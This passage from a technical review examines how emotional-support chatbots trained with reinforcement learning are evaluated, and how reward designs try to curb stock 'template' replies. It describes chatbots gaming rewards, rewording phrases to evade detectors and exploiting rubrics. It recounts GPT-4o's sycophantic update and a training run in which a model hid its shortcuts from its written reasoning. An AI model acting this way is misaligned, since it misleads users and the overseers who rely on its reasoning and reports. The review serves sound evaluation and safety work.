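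EMPA's index also starts well above zero. It combines outcome, efficiency and stability, and the published component scores imply weights of 40%, 20% and 40%. KARDIA-R1, another chatbot in the comparison, had an outcome score of 0.8 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro but an index of 11.4, so an index of about 15 is close to the bottom. The outcome component measures users' progress more directly than the index does.

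| EMPA outcome score | Untrained | RLVER |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.3 | 15.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7 | 10.5 |

RLVER may have become slightly warmer without becoming more perceptive. On EQBench3, its warmth score rose by 0.4 to 1.1 points under all three judges, while its score for psychological insight changed by less than 0.4. Most of these differences were no larger than the variation between runs, but the increase in warmth under GPT-5.5 was larger.

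### Explaining RLVER's weak transfer

RLVER keeps much more of its gain when the judge changes than when the benchmark changes. The natural explanation is that RLVER learned to do well in the kind of conversation used in training, with eight hidden intentions and a mood score that responds to encouragement, and that little of this carries over to other conversations. Either template replies or a narrow skill could produce this pattern.

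RLVER's result may have other explanations. Huang and colleagues were presenting a rival method and chose the benchmarks. The result also depends on which of RLVER's four versions they ran and whether they used the prompt it was trained with, since a chatbot trained to plan before replying may do badly without that instruction. RLVER also never practised analysing a written conversation, as EQBench3 requires, so its score on that benchmark is weak evidence of how well it comforts people.

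MICA may have had an advantage on EMPA, because three of EMPA's seven authors also worked on MICA. RLVER has done well on at least one unfamiliar test, the one by S K and colleagues.

A developer could test some of these explanations by having EMPA's simulated users talk to RLVER and report SAGE's emotion score, then having EMPA's judge score the same dialogues. If RLVER does well on the emotion score but badly with the judge, the two benchmarks are rewarding different things. If it does badly on both, the unfamiliar users are the more likely cause.

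### CARE's scores under the same scrutiny

The same caution applies to CARE's results. Its EMPA score is 95.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 38.4 with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is from the same family as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the replies during CARE's training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the example rubrics that CARE's rubric generator learned from.

A bias in DeepSeek towards a chatbot that its own model family had trained can't explain the whole gap, though, because Gemini also gave CARE 83.5. CARE's lead over MICA was 44 points with DeepSeek, 55 with Gemini and 13 with GPT-5.5, but such a bias should have made the lead largest with DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 may be stricter, or it may penalise something that the other two judges reward.

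EMPA is also less independent of CARE than it looks. Huang and colleagues took the three dimensions weighted in CARE's rubrics from EMPA, so they in effect trained CARE on a version of EMPA's marking scheme. The Sentient Benchmark isn't independent either, since they trained the CARE chatbot in the table with RLVER's procedure.

On EQBench3, the most distant of the three tests, CARE gained 13, 16 and 6 points over the untrained model. This is good evidence of some transfer, and the gains are far larger than RLVER's. But under GPT-5.5, CARE's warmth score fell from 9.7 to 7.8. CARE came first under every judge on every benchmark, so its rank is much more certain than the size of its improvement.

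*When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), a study of emotional support for uncooperative users, warns that language-model judges may overvalue fluent, well-structured replies and miss subtle failures that a human expert would notice. Using more language-model judges does not remove this risk. The study recommends adding ratings from experts or trained people.

### RLVER's check on five capabilities

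Wang and colleagues also tried to look beyond the emotion score, using five other ratings. Three are the ratings for empathic depth, core insight and solution crafting described earlier. The other two are dialogue guidance, which means moving from listening to problem-solving at the right time, and style adaptability, which means changing role and tone to suit the user.

All four trained versions beat the untrained model on all five. The largest differences between the algorithms were in the following scores.

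| Capability | Versions compared | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic depth | With reasoning | 3.56 | 3.10 |
| Core insight | With reasoning | 3.44 | 3.02 |
| Solution crafting | Without reasoning | 3.77 | 3.53 |

Wang and colleagues call this an external and objective evaluation. It is external in that the judge didn't use the emotion score, and the scales explicitly give low marks to stock phrases. But the same group designed both the scales and the training, and a language model applied the scales. No human ratings show whether a score of 3.5 means what the scale describes.

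The scales are also a poor fit for short conversations. A 5 for style adaptability requires a role that the chatbot and user have developed over a long relationship, which can't happen in eight turns. If the judge reads the whole dialogue, the simulated user's grateful responses could also make an ordinary chatbot reply look insightful. To prevent this, a developer can end the transcript at the reply being rated.

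### How SAGE compares with human measures

Most of these tests still depend on simulated users, so their value depends on whether real people would react the same way. For the SAGE simulator, besides the questionnaire correlation reported earlier, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the emotion score and ratings of how natural, attentive and connected the dialogue was. DeepSeek-V3 again supplied the ratings, using criteria that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written, so both correlations show only that one model's judgements are consistent with each other.

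People took part only in the check, described earlier, on the direction of mood changes. The simulator matched the majority of the four annotators in 90% of the 100 contexts. Annotators also judged its reasoning about the user's feelings reasonable 89.5% of the time, but they had already read that reasoning, which may have persuaded them.

The annotators weren't in distress, and they received the same persona, background and hidden intention as the simulator. Their agreement with the simulator shows that it interprets its instructions much as people would, but not that a person who had really lost a job would feel better after the same reply.

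Zhang and colleagues also replaced DeepSeek-V3, the original simulator, with three other models and ranked ten chatbots with each. The rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.94. This is reassuring for comparisons between very different chatbots like these, which scored from 19 to 66 with DeepSeek-V3. But two checkpoints from the same run may differ by only a few points, and simulators could still disagree about which is better.

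Other evidence that simulated distress is realistic is limited to the troubles that simulated users describe. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people practised supporting a language model that played someone with a personal or work problem. Afterwards, 91% said that the troubles seemed "quite a bit" or "very much" realistic. The question didn't cover how the simulated person reacted to support, so a model that gives a convincing account of being made redundant may still respond unrealistically to praise.

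### Simulated users are easier to please

Studies comparing simulated users with real ones have found large differences, though most of these studies cover areas other than emotional support. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar in style and rarely frustrated, and they gave more positive feedback than people did. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap. Combining pairs of simulators with different weaknesses narrowed the gap.

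The same problem seems likely in emotional support. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) says that most existing simulators cooperate too much and seldom resist advice or hold back information. Its own simulator learned from posts in online support groups instead. Having experts play the users doesn't fully solve the problem, because they too can only approximate the history and stakes of a real case, as *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* points out.

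An easy simulated user matters most when a chatbot trains on it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by using GRPO to train copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages people had sent to ChatGPT-type systems. The researchers then tested the assistants with other simulators and with 283 people, who did writing tasks over at least five turns and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn.

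| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing model | Trained with the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| A new simulator, fine-tuned on different messages | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People (share of choices won against the untrained assistant) | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-playing simulator but differ by 10 points with the new one. People could also tell the difference. Suh and colleagues conclude that testing with unfamiliar simulators can be a practical substitute for testing with people.

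However, the assistant trained with the role-playing model still gained 12 points with a new simulator (middle column), yet people liked it no better than the untrained one. A clear gain with one new simulated user therefore isn't enough to claim that real users will benefit. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated conversations covered many topics, while the people only did writing tasks. The same judges also scored the assistants in training and in the simulator tests, so part of the 12-point gain may reflect the judges' preferences.

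RLVER's simulator resembles the weaker kind, since it is a language model playing a written persona. On a separate benchmark, Suh and colleagues found that adding personas helped less than fine-tuning on real messages, and that using a larger role-playing model didn't help significantly. A developer of an emotional-support chatbot should therefore look for a simulator trained on messages from distressed people, used with their consent, before paying for a larger role-playing model.

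### Why approval at first reading is a weak test

The cheapest way to involve people is to show them replies and ask which they prefer. Huang and colleagues did this with 15 annotators with backgrounds in psychology. Each annotator read 30 conversations and chose the best next reply from CARE, MICA and RLVER, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and MICA's 23.9%.

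MICA had led RLVER by 32 points on the Sentient Benchmark and 26 on EMPA with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, but here annotators chose the two about equally often, 104 and 107 times. The benchmarks may have exaggerated MICA's advantage, or its advantage may appear only over a longer conversation. The method also hides some of the difference, because annotators named only their favourite. If MICA had come second every time CARE won, the counts would not show it.

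A deeper problem with using these tests to detect templates is that someone who reads one reply can't see that the chatbot gives the same reply to everyone. Formulaic replies got high ratings in the earlier Reddit experiment, which shows how badly this can mislead. Annotators are also calmer than the user, don't need anything from the chatbot, and may not know what the user wanted.

A matching task would be more informative, though it is a suggestion rather than an established test. The developer collects one chatbot's replies to six users with different needs and removes details such as names and events. Readers then get descriptions of the users' needs and match each reply to a user. Random guessing gives one correct match on average. If readers do no better than that, the replies contain little information about the users' needs, even if each one sounds kind.

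Even real users can approve of a chatbot that is getting worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but soon withdrew the update because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please and agree. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests, which compared a small number of users' reactions to the new version with other users' reactions to the old one.

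Some of OpenAI's expert testers said, after spending time with the model, that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. They hadn't specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked it. In press coverage reproduced in ISPR's *Perils of presence*, OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update despite the positive results. It released the update. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

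OpenAI explained at the time, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

This closely parallels a template in an emotional-support chatbot. A stock reply can please users the first time they see it, and nobody will measure the repetition unless they decide to look for it. The testers' vague unease was evidence, even though they hadn't identified the cause. A developer who hears the same complaint from several testers should delay the release and read replies to many different users until the cause is clear.

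People's opinion of a chatbot can also be a poor measure of its effect on them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a decision about a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They found the chatbots more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donated no differently.

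Advice from chatbots can still matter. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. These were self-reports on matters where people may have wanted advice, whereas Maier and colleagues observed a single decision involving money. A developer should therefore ask users later what they did and how it turned out, as well as whether they liked the conversation.

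### Following users for weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant long-term experiment. The researchers varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot's replies were by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. The replies ranged from formal and distant to warm and personal, with the chatbot talking freely about itself. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different settings, and each participant talked with the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

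| Outcome | Warm versions compared with distant ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging users found it, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging users found it, 20th session | +4 points |
| Mood after a conversation, averaged over the month | +2.5 points |
| How helpful users found it | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Emotional health after a month | No difference (within about 0.05 standard deviations) |

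The mood measure is the human equivalent of RLVER's reward. Training on it would have favoured the warm chatbot from the first day, although users' emotional health was no better after a month. The lift in mood shrank over time. Users of the warm versions felt better understood than users of the distant ones, but that feeling declined from week to week. Users may have begun to find the warmth insincere, although Kirk and colleagues didn't measure whether the chatbot's replies were repetitive.

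People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. Compared with people in a separate study who had only one conversation, at the start of the month, the emotional group did no worse and the political group did better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed opportunity more than direct harm, but they hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies.

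The experiment shows that an immediate lift in mood isn't a reliable sign of lasting benefit. We can't tell from the results how a purpose-built emotional-support chatbot would do, because the participants represented the general population rather than people seeking help, and the model had no training in support. A warm chatbot can still respond to what a particular person needs, so a warm manner isn't the same as a template.

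A chatbot can also affect users' relationships with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The finding in the title suggests that an emotional-support chatbot that always agrees could make talking to friends feel like more effort, which testers would miss if they asked users only about the chatbot.

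Trials therefore need to measure outcomes that a satisfied user might not mention. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measures loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. A control group is just as important, because it can show whether a chatbot prevented a decline. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a wellbeing app for US students, tests for this as well as for improvement. Students who feel no better by the end of term may still have benefited if those without the app feel worse.

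### An order of tests

The tests differ in cost by several orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to start with those that need no new conversations. The sizes below are judgements, not published standards.

| Test | Rough size | What a good result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge from another model family scores saved dialogues | 200 dialogues | The improvement exists only in the training scorer's marks | Judges may share tastes |
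| A different model plays the users in the same scenarios | 200 new dialogues | The chatbot exploits one simulator | It may have learned the format of the scenarios |
| A benchmark by another group, with different users and scoring | The full benchmark | The improvement is limited to the training scenarios | Simulated users may all be too easy |
| People compare replies and do the matching task | 300 judgements of each kind | Only language models like the replies | Readers aren't the users |
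| Volunteers with real but mild problems talk to the chatbot | 100 or more people per chatbot | The support works only on simulated users | A good first conversation may not lead to lasting benefit |
| A randomised trial over several weeks | 400 to 1,600 people per group | The benefit is only a brief lift in mood | Effects on people unlike the participants |

The comparison of replies needs 300 independent judgements for about an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 58%, the figure that Suh and colleagues found. It needs more judgements if each person makes several. The trial needs 400 people per group for the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and nearly 1,600 per group for an effect of 0.1. Adjusting for how people felt at the start reduces the number of people the trial needs.

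Simulated tests use few enough resources to run on several checkpoints. For tests with people, three versions are usually enough: the untrained model, the checkpoint with the best independent score, and the last checkpoint. Readers who compare replies should also see some from one of the fixed-reply chatbots that the developer built to test the reward. If they like those replies as much as the trained chatbot's, their approval isn't evidence that the trained chatbot is skilled.

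Live tests need more care, because a volunteer who begins with a mild problem may disclose a serious one. A trained person should monitor the conversations and be able to take over. For ethical reasons, volunteers also have to know they are talking to a machine, and knowing this affects the results. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which people felt less heard once they learned that a comforting message came from an AI. Blind comparisons of replies may therefore overstate how much support a chatbot will give in use.

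## Changing the training once a shortcut appears

A fix only works if it addresses what caused the template. Researchers have had more success with narrower changes than with the most obvious fix, which is to make the simulated user harder to please. That change made RLVER's chatbots worse.

| Likely cause | Typical sign | Change to the training |
|---|---|---|
| The reward doesn't discourage repetition | Replies grow more alike late in training | Lower the reward for similar replies |
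| Many practice turns call for nothing but a stock line | Stock sympathy appears in every kind of turn | Train on turns that changed the user's state |
| One reward covers the whole dialogue | Filler turns become as common as useful ones | Reward each turn separately |
| The criteria never change | The chatbot keeps comforting a user who has asked for advice | Write new criteria at each turn |
| The chatbot is overconfident in one strategy | That strategy displaces the others | Reward accuracy together with suitable confidence |

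Each change also gives the chatbot something new to exploit.

### Lowering the reward for repetition

*PEER* trains a chatbot to write three reasoning steps before each reply: where the conversation stands, how the user feels, and which strategy to use. A reward model gives 0.5 points for each step it accepts, 0.5 for a reply at least as good as a reference reply, and 1 for the correct format. To discourage repetition, the training then divides this reward, *r*:

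new reward = *r* / [(1 + τ*s*₁)(1 + τ*s*₂)].

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two cosine measures described earlier: similarity within the GRPO group and similarity to the dialogue history. The factor τ protects short replies such as "hello", which are bound to resemble one another:

τ = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(*L* − 5))),

where *L* is the group's average reply length in words. At one word, τ is 0.12, so the penalty is slight. At 15 words, it is 0.99.

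The next table uses invented replies and sets τ to 1.

| Reply | Original reward | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, with every step accepted | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.11 |
| Distinctive, with one faulty step | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.37 |
| Distinctive, with one faulty step and a poor final reply | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.10 |

The second reply now scores higher than the template, as intended. But the third reply, which is clearly worse, now scores almost as high as the template, so a chatbot can earn reward by being unusual.

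*PEER* compared three versions of its chatbot. The first learned only from example dialogues, the second added reinforcement learning, and the third added the reweighting. Two language models scored diversity, empathy and safety on ESC-Eval, a benchmark of short conversations with simulated users.

| Measure | Examples only | Reinforcement learning | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity (0–100) | 62.6 | 67.9 | 78.5 |
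| Empathy (0–100) | 79.9 | 91.0 | 92.7 |
| Safety (0–100) | 87.5 | 96.3 | 91.6 |
| SAGE emotion score | 26.0 | 73.5 | 85.1 |
| SAGE dialogues that failed | 47.5% | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| Word overlap between replies (Self-BLEU-1) | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.151 |

Reweighting raised the diversity score by more than 10 points and cut failed dialogues by two thirds. But the overlap in wording between replies barely changed, so the judges must have been responding to something other than wording. The safety score fell by almost 5 points, possibly because some stock replies are worth repeating, such as telling a person in danger to contact a crisis line.

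The method also has two weaknesses against templates. First, if all the replies in a group are about equally repetitive, reweighting divides their rewards by about the same amount, and GRPO's comparison within the group cancels this out. The penalty therefore has the least effect when most replies already follow the template. Second, the method penalises similarity between replies to the same user, which also rises as the model becomes more skilled, but not similarity between replies to different users, which is the better sign of a template.

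Zhan and colleagues addressed repetition at the level of strategies instead. Their method, MINT, adds a reward for changing strategy between one reply and the next:

*D* = Σ *Q*(*k*) log [*Q*(*k*) / *P*(*k*)].

*Q*(*k*) is strategy *k*'s share of the new reply, and *P*(*k*) is its share of the supporter's previous reply. Adding 0.1 to every count avoids division by zero. If the previous reply had two sentences of validation and the new one has two questions, *D* is about 2.0. If both replies consist only of validation, *D* is 0.

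Adding this reward to the quality reward lowered the chance that the 4B model repeated a strategy in its next reply to 0.42, from 0.67 with the quality reward alone. Before training, the chance was 0.57. Empathy ratings stayed as high as with the quality reward alone (4.67 and 4.62). The trained and untrained models both used about 4.7 strategies per reply, so the fall came from changing strategies rather than using fewer. In the 1.7B model, repetition only returned to its level before training, 0.51. A method that encouraged varied word choice left repetition at 0.57 in the 4B model and 0.63 in the 1.7B model.

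MINT's reward compares each reply only with the one before it, so a chatbot could score well by alternating praise and questions with every user. The test couldn't reveal this habit because the previous reply always came from a human supporter. The reward also discourages a chatbot from repeating a strategy the user still needs. Someone who wants to vent may need three turns of listening in a row.

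### Training on turns that made a difference

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Listening to the Echo*, trace part of the problem to the practice data. Many supporter turns in emotional-support datasets are lines such as "I understand how you feel", and a chatbot that trains on all of them gets a lot of practice at being generic. Their method, RAPO, has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads each finished dialogue and marks the turns where the supporter's reply changed the user's emotional state or the direction of the conversation. Training uses only those turns.
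2. The chatbot writes several replies for each marked turn, and a simulated user reacts to each reply.
3. A judge reads all the replies and reactions together, then ranks the replies, scores them and writes a criticism of each.
4. GRPO trains the chatbot on the scores, and the chatbot also learns from the criticism of its worst reply.

To learn from the criticism, the chatbot calculates the probability of each next word twice, once as usual and once after reading the user's reaction and the criticism. Training moves the first set of probabilities towards the second. Suppose the criticism is that the user wanted recognition instead of sympathy, and reading it lowers the probability of "sorry" from 0.30 to 0.03. The training signal for that word is log(0.03/0.30), or −2.3, so "sorry" becomes less likely at that point. Words that the criticism doesn't affect stay about as likely as before, whereas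 an ordinary low score would make every word in the reply less likely.

Ye and colleagues tested the chatbots on ESC-Eval, scored here from 0 to 4, and EmoHarbor, scored from 1 to 5. In EmoHarbor, GPT-4o plays 100 users with detailed profiles and rates how well the support fits each one.

| Training | ESC-Eval, Qwen2.5-7B | EmoHarbor, Qwen2.5-7B | EmoHarbor, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 | 2.10 | 2.99 |
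| Copying example replies, all turns | 1.97 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Copying example replies, marked turns only | 2.00 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| GRPO with a fixed rubric | 1.98 | 2.02 | 2.59 |
| RAPO | 2.00 | 2.27 | 3.04 |

Plain GRPO raised Qwen's score on ESC-Eval from 1.27 to 1.98 but lowered it on EmoHarbor from 2.10 to 2.02. We would expect this pattern if the chatbot had learned to sound supportive without fitting its replies to the user. Qwen's fall of 0.08 could be noise, but Llama's fall of 0.40 is less likely to be.

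RAPO reached 2.00 and 2.27 with Qwen. However, it beat the untrained models on EmoHarbor by only 0.17 for Qwen and 0.05 for Llama, so its main benefit for Llama was avoiding the damage that GRPO did. The ESC-Eval scores are not very informative, because copying example replies did just as well. RAPO also trained with the same simulated user that ESC-Eval uses, so EmoHarbor is the more independent test.

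The two rows for copied examples show the effect of selecting turns alone. It improved the EmoHarbor score by 0.14 for Qwen and 0.03 for Llama, but both models still ended far below where they started. In the reinforcement-learning part, the simulated reactions and the written criticism each added a little. Qwen scored 2.18 on EmoHarbor without the reactions and 2.22 without the criticism. People who compared 50 pairs of replies preferred the full method to the version with neither by 42% to 24%, with the rest tied, but 50 pairs are too few to rule out chance.

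Selecting turns can introduce its own bias. Listening quietly while someone vents may be right even if it has no visible effect, so GPT-4o may leave out such turns and the chatbot won't practise them. The simulated user also reacts only to the latest reply, which could favour flattery that feels good immediately. Ye and colleagues didn't test how much the results depend on the choice of simulator.

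### Rewarding each turn

Under a single reward for the whole dialogue, filler turns get the same credit as the turn that helped. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, instead reward each turn for how far it moves the user towards a supported state. They use EMPA's three needs as coordinates, so the distance still to cover is

φ = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²),

and the reward for a turn is the fall in that distance:

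*r*ₜ = φₜ₋₁ − φₜ.

The woman in the earlier example, who left her job to study, has needs of 4 for understanding, 6 for feelings and 12 for ability to act, so her distance is 14. If the chatbot recognises her tiredness and restores her faith in the decision, its reply earns marks of 0, 1 and 3. Her needs fall to 4, 5 and 9, and the distance becomes √(16 + 25 + 81), or 11.05. The reward is 14 − 11.05 = 2.95. If the next reply leaves her needs unchanged, its reward is 0, even though she is still better off than at the start. A slogan that earned −2 on all three needs in the first turn would have had a reward of −3.2.

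This reward alone would discourage questions, which often help only later. MICA therefore also calculates a return for each turn, which adds the rewards of later turns at a discount:

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + 0.95*r*ₜ₊₁ + 0.95²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

If a question gets a reward of 0 but leads to the reply that gets 2.95, and the dialogue ends there, the question's return is 0.95 × 2.95 = 2.8. MICA compares each turn's return with the returns at the same turn in the other dialogues of its group. It also compares the turn's immediate reward with the immediate rewards of all turns in the group, then averages the two results.

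GRPO used the same turn rewards but added them into one total for the dialogue, so the difference between the methods is how they assign credit.

| Model | EMPA score, untrained | GRPO | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

Training Qwen2.5-7B with only the immediate reward gave a score of 50.8, and training it with only the return gave 54.5, so most of the gain came from crediting turns separately, which both methods do. MICA also passed an average of 8.7 of EMPA's 30 test cases, compared with 1.3 for GRPO.

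These gains may overstate how much better the support became, because Zhang and colleagues trained the chatbots in an environment adapted from EMPA. On EQ-Bench, which is further from the training task, MICA's lead over GRPO was only 1.1 to 3.0 points. Replacing the judge used in training changed the EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. The chatbots therefore probably did not exploit one judge's quirks, but all three judges worked within EMPA's scheme.

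Without the discount, MICA's turn rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a chatbot can't raise its total by upsetting a user and then comforting them. But clearer credit doesn't correct a judge that overrates a stock move. If paraphrasing gets a small positive score from every user, training with MICA will make the chatbot paraphrase, probably sooner than GRPO would. This may have happened in the version that Huang and colleagues trained, which mostly paraphrased the user's feelings.

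### Writing new criteria at each turn

A fixed rubric rewards comfort as much after a user asks for advice as before. CARE, the method from Huang and colleagues, avoids this by using a separate model, the rubric writer, to change the criteria and their weights at every turn. CARE did better than RLVER and MICA under three judges.

Suppose a comforting reply earns marks of 0.5 for understanding, 0.9 for validating feelings and 0.1 for helping the user act. While the user is upset, the rubric might weight these at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, giving the reply a reward of 0.66. Once the user asks what to do, the weights might change to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the same marks would give a reward of 0.34. A chatbot that always comforted would then lose reward when the user asked for advice.

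The rubric writer is an 8-billion-parameter model that learns in two stages. In the first, it imitates about 1,500 rubrics. A larger model wrote these after seeing the dialogue, a reference reply and the strategies in that reply, and two judges filtered out poor ones. The rubric writer sees only the preceding dialogue.

The second stage uses 2,800 pairs of replies to conversations with real users. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the preferred reply. The rubric writer produces a rubric without seeing either reply, and a judge then uses it to score both. The writer's reward increases with the preferred reply's lead over the other, up to a limit. The writer also gets a small reward for giving the highest weight to the kind of support that the preferred reply used most, and for following the required format.

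The researchers then freeze the rubric writer and use it to train the chatbot. At each turn, the chatbot writes six replies, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash marks all six against the same rubric. The weighted average of the marks replaces the original RLVER or MICA reward.

To find out which parts mattered, Huang and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested the resulting chatbots on the Sentient Benchmark.

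| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| A single score from a reward model | 22.9 |
| Rubric writer after the first stage only | 28.2 |
| Rubrics with the same six criteria at every turn | 41.6 |
| Rubrics with equal weights at every turn | 64.2 |
| Full method | 91.4 |

Changing the criteria mattered more than changing the weights, and the second training stage mattered most. That stage added 63 points to the chatbot's score, but its measured effect on the rubrics was much smaller. On 166 new pairs, the rubrics scored the reply that people preferred higher than the other in 47.6% of cases after the first stage alone, and in 59.4% once finished. The finished rubrics scored the other reply higher in 29.1% of cases, and the rest were ties. It is unclear why a 12-point improvement in the rubrics should raise the chatbot's score so much.

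A chatbot has plenty of room to exploit rubrics that disagree with people in almost three pairs out of ten. A frozen rubric writer may also follow patterns that the chatbot can learn, such as nearly always giving most weight to feelings in early turns. The chatbot could then move from comfort to explanation in a fixed order and fit most rubrics without responding to what the user says. When training also credits later turns, as it does if CARE supplies the reward for MICA, the chatbot could earn more reward by steering users towards topics with easy rubrics.

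Huang and colleagues warn that an adaptive reward can make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance. Better adaptation could make both harder to spot, since a manipulative reply that suits the user won't look like a template.

### Correcting a skewed choice of strategy

Zhou and colleagues deal with chatbots that favour one strategy out of misplaced confidence. After training a model on ESConv's example replies, they have it answer each conversation ten times and record the strategies it chooses. The share of answers that match the human supporter's strategy is *c*, and *e* is the strategy entropy of the ten answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the reward is

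*c* + (1 − *e*) if at least one answer matched,

*c* + *e* if none did.

The first line rewards the model for settling on one strategy when some of its answers use the right one. The second rewards it for trying other strategies when none do. If six of the ten answers ask a question, as the human did, and four give praise, *c* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.32, so the reward is 1.28. If all ten give praise when the human asked a question, the reward is 0. If the ten answers are spread evenly over five wrong strategies, the reward is 0.77.

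On ESConv, this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's preference bias to 1.12, compared with 1.73 for GRPO with an ordinary reward for correct answers. Accuracy, measured as F1 averaged over the strategies, was almost the same (26.2% and 26.3%), so the lower bias didn't come from better choices overall. With Llama, the bias fell from 1.27 to 1.03 and accuracy rose slightly. On a second dataset, ExTES, the two methods had nearly equal bias (0.64 and 0.65 for Qwen). Rewarding entropy without accuracy gave unstable results.

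The second line of the reward has a loophole if a conversation stays in the group with no matches throughout training, even after the model improves. Always choosing the right strategy then earns 1 + 0 = 1, while choosing at random from all eight earns 0.125 + 1 = 1.125. A developer should therefore move conversations to the first group as soon as the model starts getting them right.

In the published formula, *c* and *e* both describe the whole set of ten answers, so every answer to the same conversation would get the same reward apart from the small drift penalty. GRPO learns from differences in reward within each set, so anyone who reuses the method needs to decide how to score individual answers.

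### The cost of training on a detector

All these methods change the reward or the practice data. A more direct approach is to penalise the chatbot whenever a measure that detected the template, such as a count of stock phrases, flags a reply. The danger is that the chatbot learns to avoid what the measure detects but still gives template replies.

In the earlier example, generic praise earned 4 points, and a tailored reply scored higher on average only if the chatbot read the user's need correctly more than 57% of the time. Deducting 2 points when a detector flags generic praise would lower that threshold to 43%. But learning to reword the praise is usually easier than learning to read users' needs, and if the rewording gets past the detector, praise earns 4 points again and the threshold returns to 57%.

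The curves can then show a large improvement even though stock replies are just as common. Suppose 60% of replies are stock reassurance, and a detector catches 90% of the familiar wordings but only 10% of new ones. Before the penalty, the detector flags 54% of replies. If the chatbot switches entirely to new wordings, the detector flags only 6%, although 60% of replies are still stock reassurance.

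Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A chatbot that plans before it replies, as RLVER's think-then-say versions do, could learn to do the same. If training penalises plans such as "use the usual reassurance", the chatbot may stop writing them and reassure everyone anyway. Developers should read the private reasoning for warning signs but keep it out of the reward.

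Rewarding a sign of skill can fail in the same way. When Zhan and colleagues rewarded the variety of strategies within each reply, the number per reply rose from about 4.5 out of ten to between 8.6 and 8.8. Because each reply now used most of the strategies, the chance that a strategy returned in the next reply rose to 0.86, and the replies became a longer template. The models also talked about themselves far more, and their empathy ratings fell slightly below those of the untrained models.

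A developer should therefore keep at least one measure of template replies out of the reward. It should be a different kind of measure from any used in the reward, because a chatbot that learns to evade one phrase detector may also evade a second. These pairings are untested suggestions.

| If the reward includes… | …keep this out of it |
|---|---|
| Similarity between replies | Mutual information between strategy and need |
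| Strategy labels | The test in which people match replies to users |
| A rubric or a judge's marks for each turn | An independent score from a different judge and simulated user |
| A list of stock phrases | Similarity between replies to different users, with names and events removed |

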